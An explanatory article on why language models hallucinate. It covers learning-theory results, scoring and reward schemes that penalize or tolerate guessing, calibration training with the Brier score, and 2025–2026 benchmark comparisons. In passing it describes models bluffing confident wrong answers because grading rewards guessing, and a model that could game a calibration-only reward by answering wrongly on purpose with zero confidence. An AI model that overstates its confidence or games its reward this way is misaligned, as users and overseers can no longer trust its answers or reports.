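| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

The newer model gave almost as many right answers as the older one and about a third as many wrong answers. Still, it was wrong on 54% of the questions it chose to answer.

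Longer tasks are harder still. The paper counts a biography as an error if it contains at least one falsehood. If a biography makes 50 claims, each with an independent 99% chance of being true, it has about a 40% chance of containing an error. A database of short answers avoids this problem because it doesn't write biographies.

A model also needs some sign of doubt in order to abstain. In an example from *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, a news article reports that a company's revenue of $2.1 billion missed analysts' expectations, but a model's summary states that the company exceeded them. The model had all the information it needed, so missing data could not have signalled doubt. If the model misread the article with high confidence, allowing it to answer "I don't know" would not have prevented the error.

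## What cannot be learned from true examples alone

The bounds for calibrated models weaken when a model departs from its source. Another group of theorems, which doesn't assume calibration, concerns whether a learner that sees only true statements can learn to tell true statements from false ones. This is difficult because false statements and true statements that nobody wrote down are both missing from the training text.

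### A game with integers

In 1967, Gold set up the problem as a game between a learner and an adversary. Both know a list of candidate languages, each of which is a set of valid strings. The adversary secretly picks one candidate as the target and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order. It must eventually reveal every string in the target and may not reveal any others. The learner can check whether a string belongs to any particular candidate, but it never finds out whether its guesses about the target are right.

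Suppose that the strings are integers and the candidates are:

- all integers
- all integers from −1 upward
- all integers from −2 upward, and so on for every negative number

Numbers in the target set stand for true statements, and all other numbers stand for plausible falsehoods. If the smallest number seen so far is −40, the target set could start at −40, start lower, or have no starting point.

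In Gold's version, the learner names a candidate after each new number. It identifies the target "in the limit" if all its guesses are right from some point on. It may make any finite number of mistakes before then, and it doesn't have to know when it has stopped making them. Even so, no learner can do this for every target on the list. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, review the proof for a slightly larger list. For this one, the adversary proceeds as follows:

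1. It reveals −1, 0, 1, 2 and so on. If it did this forever, the target would be "from −1 upward", so a successful learner must guess that at some point.
2. When the learner does, the adversary reveals −2 and then continues upward from where it left off, until the learner guesses "from −2 upward".
3. It then reveals −3, and continues in the same way.

If the learner never makes the guess the adversary is waiting for, it fails on that target. Otherwise the adversary goes on to reveal every integer, so the target is "all integers", and the learner has guessed something else infinitely often.

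Learning fails here only because "all integers" is one of the candidates. Without it, the learner could always guess that the target starts at the smallest number seen so far, and eventually be right. The computer scientist Dana Angluin found the general condition for learnability in 1980. Each candidate needs a "tell-tale", a finite set of its members that no strictly smaller candidate contains. For "from −40 upward", the number −40 is enough, since every other candidate that contains it is larger. "All integers" has no tell-tale, because any finite set of integers is also contained in a smaller candidate that starts at the set's lowest number.

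Every finite list of candidate languages meets Angluin's condition, but most interesting infinite lists don't. Even the list of all regular languages, which are far simpler than human languages, fails it.

### Valid output without identification

Kleinberg and Mullainathan gave the learner the easier task of producing a valid string that the adversary hasn't revealed yet. In the integer game, it can name a number larger than any it has seen. Every candidate that fits the data contains that number, so the learner is right from its first answer and never needs to know the target.

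Their main theorem is that one algorithm can do this for every countable list of infinite languages, meaning any list whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The algorithm makes only finitely many errors, whatever the target language and the order of the examples.

A learner that keeps the first candidate on its list until an example contradicts it, then moves to the next, fails if "all integers" comes first. No example ever contradicts that candidate, so the learner could go on naming numbers such as −1,000 when the target starts at −40.

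Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm is more cautious. After *t* examples, it looks at the first *t* candidates and discards those the examples contradict. It keeps a remaining candidate only if it lies inside every earlier one that remains. The kept candidates form a chain, each inside the one before, and the algorithm generates from the last and smallest.

The target joins this chain after finitely many examples and stays there. An earlier candidate can keep the target out only if it lacks one of the target's strings, and the adversary eventually reveals that string, which eliminates the candidate. Once the target has joined, the smallest candidate in the chain lies inside it, so everything the learner generates is valid. In the integer game, once the learner has seen −40 and enough other numbers, the chain consists of "all integers" and "from −40 upward", and the learner generates from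 the second.

With a finite list, the learner is certain to be right after some fixed number of examples. An infinite list may have no such number, and the learner may never be able to detect that it has stopped making errors. The learner may also generate from a smaller and smaller part of the target over time. Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether every method that achieves validity must give up breadth, the ability to produce the full range of valid strings.

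### Why full coverage risks falsehood

To achieve breadth in the integer game, a learner has to determine whether its possible outputs should include −41. That number is a falsehood if the target starts at −40, but if the target is all integers, leaving out −41 and everything below it omits infinitely many truths. More examples don't help, because the same question arises just below the new smallest number.

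The adversary's strategy against identification also works here. It reveals numbers from −1 upward until the learner's range, the set of strings it can produce, is exactly the unseen part of "from −1 upward". Then it reveals −2 and continues until the range is exactly the unseen part of "from −2 upward", and so on. Either the learner's range stays wrong forever for one of these targets, or the target is all integers and the range repeatedly misses infinitely many of them.

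Kalavasis and colleagues proved that this trade-off is general. They assume the examples are drawn independently from a distribution that gives positive probability to every string in the target and to no others. They require both breadth, as defined earlier, and consistency. Consistency means that the probability that the trained model can produce any invalid string approaches 0 as the number of examples grows.

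If the list is not identifiable, no training algorithm achieves both properties. The theorem assumes that the learner sees only true examples and that a program can determine, for any string, whether the trained model could produce it. The second assumption holds for every system that writes one token at a time, including a language model that uses a code interpreter. The proof needs this assumption because it checks which strings the model can produce to turn a model with both properties into a method of identification.

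Without the breadth requirement, consistency is possible for every countable list, and the probability of failure falls exponentially with the number of examples. The two results together show that the breadth requirement causes the impossibility.

Later work removed the condition on the model. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) constructs a list for which no generator of any kind can cover the target, even if it is allowed finitely many invalid strings after training stops. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves that, with no restriction on the generator, full breadth without falsehoods is possible exactly when the list is identifiable.

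### Settling for less than full breadth

Allowing the model to miss a finite number of valid strings doesn't help in the integer game, where every candidate with a starting point lacks infinitely many of the integers. It does help when the candidates are the set of all positive integers and, for each positive integer, the set that lacks only that one. A learner can leave out the smallest number it hasn't seen. If the target lacks 17, the learner will eventually have seen 1 to 16, and from then on it leaves out 17. If the target is all the positive integers, the learner leaves out one valid number at any given time.

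In that last case, the omitted number keeps changing as the adversary reveals more. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that if the learner's range must eventually stop changing, the task is no longer easier when finitely many omissions are allowed than when full breadth is required.

Breadth can also mean the share of the target that the learner produces over the whole game. An algorithm by Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei produces at least half the target for every countable list. No algorithm can guarantee more, since the adversary may reveal the other half before the learner produces it.

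This positive result is compatible with the trade-off because the result counts every string the learner produces over the whole game. A learner that has seen −40 can safely name −39, and after −90 appears it can also name −89. Over an infinite game it may cover much of the target, even though at any moment its range stops at the smallest number seen so far. A model that has finished training is more like the learner at one moment, so the trade-off applies to it more directly.

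### Errors at a limited rate

Real models don't stop hallucinating after finitely many errors. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) therefore allows infinitely many errors and limits their rate, the long-run share of steps at which the learner's output is wrong. A learner that errs only at steps 1, 10, 100 and so on makes infinitely many errors at a rate of zero.

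They prove that for every error rate above zero, up to 100%, some collection of languages can be generated by an algorithm at that rate but not at any lower one. For another collection, an algorithm can achieve a zero rate but cannot keep the number of errors finite. The same hierarchy exists when the learner may not repeat itself, so it cannot lower its rate by producing the same few truths over and over.

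For the collections at the top of the hierarchy, a learner may never produce a valid string. One example is the collection of all infinite sets of positive integers. The adversary can work out what a given learner will output, reveal only numbers the learner hasn't output, and let the revealed numbers be the target. Since the learner must output a number that hasn't been revealed yet, its output is never in the target.

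Accepting more falsehoods doesn't always guarantee broader coverage. Panigrahi and colleagues describe a collection for which a learner can stop making errors but covers only a vanishing share of the target, and no amount of hallucination lets it guarantee a larger share.

These separations require uncountable collections, which are too large to put in even an infinite numbered list. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm makes only finitely many errors on any countable collection. The languages that computer programs can define form a countable collection, because every program is a finite text. The hierarchy therefore doesn't imply a minimum error rate for chatbots. It shows that if a learner assumes little enough about what the truth could be, it can't avoid frequent errors even with unlimited true examples.

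### Detecting hallucinations

A separate program for catching a model's errors faces the same limit as the model itself. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) considers a detector that sees true examples and can check whether a given model is able to produce any particular string. The detector must decide whether the model can produce any falsehood at all, and its verdict must be right from some point on. The paper proves that this is possible for exactly those lists that are identifiable.

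One half of the proof builds a detector from a method for identifying a language. At each step, the detector takes the method's current guess and checks more of the strings the model can produce, looking for any outside the guessed language. Once the guess is right, the detector will eventually find a falsehood if there is one.

The other half uses a detector to identify the target. It treats each candidate as a language model that can produce exactly the strings in that candidate. Examples eventually rule out any candidate that lacks part of the target, and the detector eventually flags any candidate that contains strings outside it. The earliest candidate to pass both tests is the target.

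In the integer game, a model that can output any integer never hallucinates if the target is all integers, but it does if the target has a starting point. A detector that settled on the right verdict would therefore also determine whether the target has a starting point, which no learner can do from true examples alone. The theorem rules out a detector that works for every model and every target, but a detector can still work for a particular model. For example, a model that outputs only positive numbers never hallucinates, because every candidate target contains them.

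The theorem explains less about why practical detectors have difficulty than Karbasi and colleagues say, because it concerns whole models, and practical detectors usually judge individual statements. A detector can trivially be right in the limit about a single statement. For example, it can call −41 false until −41 appears among the true examples, and true afterwards. It will eventually settle on the right verdict, but until then it rejects every truth it hasn't seen, which makes it useless in practice. The theorem doesn't explain why a better detector of this kind is hard to build.

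Detection becomes possible if the detector is also given false statements labelled as false. Suppose that every string eventually appears with a correct label. The detector reports a hallucination as soon as it finds a string labelled false that the model can produce, and otherwise reports none. If the model can output −41 and the target starts at −40, the detector reports a hallucination once −41 appears with its label. Karbasi and colleagues state the theorem for countable lists, but the method doesn't use the list.

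This detector only finds falsehoods that someone has already recognised. If the model never hallucinates, the detector's verdict is correct from the start, but no finite number of labels can confirm it. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many false examples a reliable detector needs and whether it still works when some labels are wrong.

### Choosing a model from a fixed set

*No Free Lunch* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2024) studies learning from a finite number of examples and measures the probability that the trained model's output is false. The abstract calls learning without hallucination "statistically *impossible* when relying solely on the training dataset", even if all the data are true. The theorem behind this claim applies to a learner that must choose its model from a fixed set.

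The set in their proof contains only two models. Imagine that every statement is a point on a line. The model Left prints random points from the left half, and Right prints random points from the right half. There are two possible worlds:

| | True statements | Left's hallucination rate | Right's hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A | The whole left half and ten million scattered points on the right | 0 | 100% |
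| World B | The whole right half and ten million scattered points on the left | 100% | 0 |

In both worlds, half of the training examples come from each side, and all of them are true. The learner can tell the worlds apart only if an example from the scattered points appears twice. With 1,000 examples, the chance of this is about 1%. Without a repeat, the learner can only guess which model is truthful, and in at least one world it chooses wrongly more than a third of the time. Collecting more examples doesn't solve the problem in general, because for any number of examples there is a world with enough scattered points to make repeats unlikely.

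Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a learner free to build any model can avoid the problem by copying its training data, like the repeater discussed earlier. A large neural network can represent far more than two models, including some that come close to copying the data. The theorem therefore shows that a learner may be unable to tell from true data alone which of its available models is truthful. It doesn't show that any existing architecture has to hallucinate.

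### What prior knowledge makes possible

Wu and colleagues show that a learner can safely do more than copy its training data if it knows enough in advance about what the set of truths could be. Their condition is that the possible sets of truths have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of statements for which every combination of true and false is possible.

The VC dimension of the integer game is 1. The number −10 can be true or false, but if −10 is true then −5 must be true, so no pair of numbers allows all four combinations of true and false.

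Let *d* be the VC dimension. With a number of examples on the order of

(*d* · ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

a learner can keep its hallucination rate below about ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Its output can also be at least as informative as the source, for any chosen measure of information, such as the probability it gives to statements outside the training data. The method considers every possible set of truths that contains all the examples. Among the models that would rarely hallucinate under any of these sets, it picks the most informative one. Wu and colleagues note that this is not computationally efficient.

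Their theorem applies to the integer game, where validity and full breadth are incompatible. This does not contradict the trade-off, because the two results measure different things. Suppose the examples are independent draws, and the learner outputs only numbers at or above the smallest it has seen. It never states a falsehood. Among 1,000 draws, each is equally likely to be the smallest, apart from ties. After 999 examples, the chance that the next one is smaller than all of them is therefore at most 1 in 1,000.

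If the target is all integers, this learner omits infinitely many truths, but on average those truths make up at most 0.1% of what the source produces. The trade-off is severe only if a model has to be able to produce every truth, however rare.

Birthdays are much harder to learn. For 1,000 people, "born on 1 January" can be true or false of each person independently, so the VC dimension is 1,000. The number of examples the theorem requires therefore grows in proportion to the number of people. This agrees with the results on facts seen only once, where knowing some birthdays doesn't help with the others.

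The prior knowledge also has to be correct. If the learner assumes the target has no gaps but the target lacks the number 7, the learner may state 7 as a truth. No number of true examples would prove the assumption wrong, because the absence of 7 from the examples could always be a coincidence.

Even correct prior knowledge may not help a learner that has to choose from a fixed set of models. Wu and colleagues give an example with two possible sets of truths, each containing 100 statements, that share one statement. The source prints only that statement. If the learner has to choose between a model that prints all of one set and a model that prints all of the other, it has an even chance of choosing the model whose statements are false 99% of the time. A learner that could choose any model could pick one that prints only the shared statement.

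### Finite data and rare statements

A developer can't work out how much data to collect from a guarantee that holds only in the limit. Charikar and Pabbaraju give an algorithm for which the required number of distinct examples depends on the target but not on the order in which the adversary reveals them. That number is at least the target's position on the list of candidates, so if the target is candidate number 10⁵⁰, the learner needs at least 10⁵⁰ distinct examples before the guarantee applies. Kalavasis and colleagues prove exponential rates, but the constants in those rates depend on the source, so the improvement can take a very long time to begin.

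The trade-off theorem also does not account for how likely each string is. Most base models can produce any string, so they have full breadth and fail the consistency requirement, whether they hallucinate in every reply or once in a billion replies. The calibration bounds are more informative here because they concern hallucination rates.

The game also doesn't let a learner express doubt. If it did, a learner that had seen nothing below −40 could say "I don't know whether −41 is valid", which would be honest whatever the target is.

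### Human feedback as a source of false examples

Gold had already shown that every countable list becomes identifiable when the learner also sees examples labelled false. The learner can guess the first candidate that agrees with every example so far, as in the method described earlier for lists of ground truth functions. Kalavasis and colleagues use this to show that a model given both true and false examples can achieve consistency and breadth for every countable list. In the integer game, the label "−41 is false" immediately rules out "all integers" and every candidate that starts at −41 or below.

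Kalavasis et al. and Karbasi et al. both see these results as theoretical support for training on human feedback. Pretraining text mostly shows a model what people write, whereas a rater can tell it that something it wrote is wrong. The theorems show that this feedback adds a kind of information that true examples lack, but not that human feedback is the only source of it. The restriction used by Wu et al. requires no labels, and a model could also check a statement against an outside record.

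Human feedback also provides much less than a complete list of labelled statements. Raters judge a finite number of replies, usually ones that the model has produced. Charikar and Pabbaraju's model of feedback is closer to this, since the learner chooses one string at each step and asks whether it belongs to the target. In the integer game, the learner could ask about −1, −2, −3 and so on, and guess "all integers" until it gets a "no". The first "no" would reveal where the target starts. If the target is all integers, a "no" never comes and the guess is right.

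The theorems also assume that the answers are correct. A rater who doesn't know whether −41 is valid can't give the missing information, and a rater who prefers a confident reply without checking it may give a wrong label.

The value of a correct label depends on how closely the facts are connected. In the integer game, one "no" eliminates infinitely many candidates. A rater who tells a model that Adam Kalai was not born on 15 June eliminates only one date for one person. Correcting every such error individually would take an enormous number of labels. But in many of these errors, the model was guessing about a person it knew little about. A model can learn from that pattern to abstain on similar questions, even if it never learns the birthdays.

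## Training and testing models to abstain or state their confidence

A rater can mark a model's guess as wrong, but the model will learn to abstain only if abstaining scores higher than guessing, and on most tests it scores lower. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why hallucinations persist through post-training, even though the model no longer has to match its training text at that stage.

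### Why right-or-wrong grading favors guessing

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that has no idea when someone's birthday is will score higher on average by guessing, because a guessed date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right and abstaining never earns the point.

Kalai and colleagues prove that the same holds for every question, whatever the model believes about the answer. They describe those beliefs as probabilities over the possible answer keys. The proof is short:

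1. Every key gives zero to abstentions, so the expected score for abstaining is zero.
2. Every key gives a point to at least one definite answer. The chances of the various definite answers therefore add up to at least 1.
3. The number of plausible answers is finite, so at least one of them has a chance above zero. Giving that answer has an expected score above zero, which beats abstaining.

The advantage of guessing adds up over a whole test. For example, two models might both correctly answer 800 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. On the remaining 200, one model answers "I don't know" and scores 800 overall. The other picks options at random and scores about 850, so it ranks higher even though it makes about 150 false statements.

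The theorem covers only tests whose questions have a definite right answer. A test can also include unanswerable questions and give a point for saying that they have no answer, and guessing an answer to those doesn't raise the score.

The theorem also applies to a test-taker that tries to maximise its score, and a benchmark alone doesn't make a model do that. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in their announcement that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations, but they think scoreboards motivate developers to build models that guess. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes how training can encourage guessing more directly. Developers usually train a model to reason by rewarding it when its final answer is right and giving it nothing otherwise, so the training itself uses right-or-wrong grading.

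### How influential benchmarks treat "I don't know"

In 2025 Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The nine included multiple-choice tests such as GPQA and MMLU-Pro, collections of math problems, and SWE-bench, which runs a set of tests on software that a model has tried to repair.

The exception was WildBench, in which an AI grader scores replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user in any meaningful way gets 3 to 4 points, while a "fair" reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 to 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a reply that looks helpful but contains a hallucination. AI graders also sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics, which further rewards bluffing.

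The sample is small, and some rankings have changed since. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) lists AA-Omniscience, which deducts points for wrong answers, among the nine tests in the company's Intelligence Index. In September 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an earlier edition of that index, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes the gains partly to fewer hallucinations. Developers can now improve a model's position in at least one general ranking by making it guess less. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, since they argued that separate hallucination tests would have little effect while the main scoreboards rewarded guessing.

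### A penalty for each confidence threshold

Their proposal is to keep the existing benchmarks and change the scoring. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" still earns nothing, but a wrong answer costs k points. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − k(1 − p)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than k/(1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence threshold t, the test has to set k/(1 + k) equal to t, which gives

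k = t/(1 − t)

For a model that is 60% sure of its answer, the best choice depends on the threshold:

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | Abstain |

(The paper gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, which is a misprint. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two-thirds.)

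Several Indian entrance exams penalize wrong answers or have done so in the past, and the American SAT used to. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should state its confidence threshold, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident and explaining the penalty. If the test doesn't state the penalty, a low one favors models that guess and a high one favors models that abstain, so the ranking depends on a choice that developers can dispute. If the test states the penalty, a single model can adjust its behavior and do best at every threshold.

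They call this ability behavioral calibration. A behaviorally calibrated model answers when its chance of being right is above the stated threshold and says "I don't know" when it is below. Suppose a model faces 100 questions. It has a 95% chance of being right on 40 of them, 60% on 30 and 20% on the remaining 30. If it is behaviorally calibrated, its expected results are:

| Stated threshold | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
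|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 | 38 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 56 | 14 | 30 |
| 0.75 | 38 | 2 | 60 |

An auditor can check this without asking the model for a probability. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 removes 30 answers, which should be right between 50% and 75% of the time. Here 18 of the 30, or 60%, are right. If 28 had been right, the model would have been abstaining too often at 0.75, and if only 5 had been right, it would have been answering too often at 0.5.

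By withholding the same 30 answers, the model avoids 12 errors but also loses 18 right answers. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does, which varies with the question and the person asking. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match the penalty to real harms, so they accept thresholds that are somewhat arbitrary but explicit.

### Scoring a stated probability

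When a model answers "I don't know", the user can't tell whether it was 60% confident in its best answer or had almost no confidence in it. The model could instead give that answer with a probability, such as "1 April, 60% confident", and let the user decide how to use it. To train this behavior, developers need a score that rewards honest probabilities, which the most obvious score does not do.

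Let q be the confidence that the model states, and let a be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the penalty is the distance between q and a. A model that is 60% sure and states q = 0.6 has an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. If it states q = 1 instead, its expected penalty falls to 0.4, so this penalty gives it an incentive to exaggerate its confidence.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, squares the distance:

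Brier score = (q − a)²

A lower score is better. If the true probability of being right is p, the expected score works out as

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second part doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence. The first part is zero when the model states its true probability and grows as the stated value moves away in either direction. For the model that is 60% sure, the average penalty is 0.24 if it states 60%, 0.33 if it states 90% and 0.40 if it states 100%. Squaring removes the incentive to exaggerate because it penalizes a confident error much more than a mild one. Statisticians call scores with this property proper scoring rules.

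A proper score still can't be the whole reward. The term p(1 − p) is zero when p is either 0 or 1, so a model can earn a perfect Brier score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence in it. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which trained for calibration alone, could encourage this.

### Training with the Brier score

Damani and colleagues combine the two kinds of grading. Their reward is

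a − (q − a)²

so a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one costs q². Taking the average gives

p² − (q − p)²

The model maximizes its expected reward for any given answer by stating the true probability p that the answer is correct, which gives an expected reward of p². Since p² increases with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Even a hopeless guess is harmless under this reward if the model labels it as one. For example, guessing a birthday with a stated confidence of 1 in 365 has an expected reward of almost zero.

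The more familiar logarithmic score is also proper, but it doesn't work here because its penalty for a confident error has no upper limit. If it replaces the Brier term, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, scores about 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0. The model would therefore score higher by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right.

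To test their reward, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight base model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. They left both paragraphs in the prompt for a third of the questions, removed one for another third and removed both for the rest, so that the model would often lack the facts it needed. The model learned to reason, answer, discuss its uncertainty and then state its confidence as a number. They also trained another copy of the base model with the usual right-or-wrong reward.

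They measured calibration by sorting answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy, with larger groups counting for more. An error of 0.37 means that the stated confidence was off by 37 percentage points on average. They repeated the test on six other datasets, covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense:

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
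|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the new reward almost eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one point. In a separate run on mathematics problems, the calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 and accuracy fell from 72.9% to 72.7%. The base model's poor calibration is consistent with the earlier finding that base models are well calibrated, because the two studies measured confidence differently. Nakkiran and colleagues measured it by the agreement among many sampled answers, while Damani and colleagues asked the model to state its confidence as a number.

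Most of the improvement came from the reward. Prompting the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had an error of 0.09 even when it was told to skip the analysis.

The result is weaker outside the training domain, where the stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average. When the model gave several incompatible answers to the same question in different attempts, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%. A user who sees only one of those answers can't notice this. The experiments also used only one small model, so they don't show how well the method works on the much larger models most people use.

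### Calibrated but uninformative

The conventionally trained model answered 63% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, and its calibration error and Brier score were both 0.37. A model with the same accuracy that stated 100% confidence in every answer would get the same two scores. It could become perfectly calibrated by stating 63% confidence every time instead, without getting any better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, so its stated confidence would not help anyone decide which answers to trust.

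Calibration therefore needs a companion measure. One option is to pick a right answer and a wrong answer at random and ask how often the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that the stated confidence carries no information, and 1 means that it separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Applied to HotpotQA, the measures look like this:

| Source of the confidence | Calibration error | Right answer ranked higher | Brier score |
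|---|---|---|---|
| Conventionally trained model's own statement | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| "63%" for every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Simple probe of that model's internal state | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Model trained with the Brier term | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The second row is a calculation, and the other rows are Damani and colleagues' measurements. The probe's measured confidence is fairly well calibrated but almost uninformative. The token probabilities rank answers better than any other method in the table but are far too high.

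The table also shows that most of the new reward's gain came from stopping the model from overstating its confidence, and only a small part from knowing which answers were doubtful. The reward lowered the Brier score from 0.37 to 0.21, but stating 63% confidence in every answer would have lowered it to 0.23.

Abstention depends on that small part. A model that is 63% confident about everything answers every question at a threshold of 0.5 and none at 0.75, so it can't drop its worst answers and keep the rest.

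A model that knows less can sometimes recognize its limits more easily. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a small model that knows no Māori can respond to a question in Māori with "I don't know" at once, while a model that knows some Māori has to work out whether it knows enough to answer.

### Errors and abstentions in recent models

OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison, described earlier, shows how much depends on the scoring. By accuracy alone, the older o4-mini beats gpt-5-thinking-mini by 24% to 22%. But it was wrong on 75% of the questions and the newer model on only 26%, so with even a small penalty for errors, of more than about 0.04 points each, the newer one wins. At a penalty of 1, the newer model scores −4 and the older one −51, so both do worse than a program that says "I don't know" to everything. (Neither result says how the models would have behaved if the questions had stated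 that penalty.)

AA-Omniscience builds such a penalty into its main score. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it as a set of 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 0.5. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version from October 2026, also reports a hallucination rate with an unusual definition:

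hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

This formula leaves out right answers, so the rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, not among all the answers it gave.

In the results from autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. The remaining figures in this table follow from those by arithmetic:

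| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Unanswered or partly right | 37% | 10% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69% |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 54 | 46 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 45 | 2 |

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Carbon, but when it doesn't have the right answer, it usually gives a wrong one instead of abstaining. It scores higher than Carbon if the penalty for an error is less than about half a point, and lower if the penalty is larger. Fable 5.1 may be the better choice for someone who can easily check each answer. Carbon is clearly better for someone who can't, because about 93% of its definite answers were right, compared with about 76% of Fable 5.1's.

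A model can also get a low hallucination rate by rarely answering. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0% and a net score of 0. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate in the autumn results, 4%, but it wasn't among the top three by net score. The rate isn't very informative unless it is reported with accuracy or the net score.

Frontier models have improved quickly on this test. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, the best net scores were barely above zero, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a hallucination rate of 91% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which means that when the model lacked the right answer, it almost always gave a wrong one instead of abstaining. The October 2026 version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so comparisons over time are inexact, but that change can't explain a difference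 between 91% and 4%. Memorisation of the published questions doesn't seem to explain the gains either, because scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models.

But progress has been uneven between developers. Artificial Analysis (2026) credited Claude Fable 5's record score in June to its accuracy rather than a low hallucination rate. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 but answered more often when uncertain, which raised its hallucination rate by 14 points to 50%. Both can rise together because the penalty for a wrong answer is only 1, so a model can expect to gain from any extra answer that is more likely to be right than wrong. Its score also rises whenever the extra right answers outnumber the extra wrong ones, even if many of those answers were more likely to be wrong.

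### Why models answer despite signs of doubt

Scoring explains why a model might learn to guess, but not what happens inside the model when it guesses. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues studied this in ten open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026). They mixed answerable questions with three kinds of unanswerable ones: questions that nobody can answer definitively, questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and questions that need several documents, one of which was missing.

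Before a model writes its first token, it assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among tokens that begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin an abstention, such as the start of "Don't know". A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. In 97.6% of cases, the margin's sign matched whether the model went on to answer or abstain.

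In random pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable question had the higher margin about 81% of the time, so the models carried some information about which questions they couldn't answer. But the margin was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

To find out why, the researchers searched each model for the components that affect the margin, which typically made up about 5% of the total. A model processes its input in layers. The components that push towards answering were concentrated in earlier layers, while those that push towards abstaining mostly acted in the last fifth of the layers, by which point the push towards answering was often too strong to reverse.

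Strengthening the late components made the models abstain more often but no better at distinguishing questions they could answer from those they couldn't. With moderate strengthening, unsupported answers fell by about a third, but the models wrongly abstained on about 42% of answerable questions, up from 32%. Even extreme strengthening didn't eliminate unsupported answers.

A better remedy was to train a small separate network to decide, from the activity of the same components, whether the model should answer. Nguyen and colleagues found that this network made the right decision 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the model's own margin, and cut wrongful abstentions from 32% to 13%. It also improved accuracy by an average of 6.9 points on two datasets not used in its training. So the models' internal activity contained information about whether a question was answerable that their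 own decisions didn't fully reflect.

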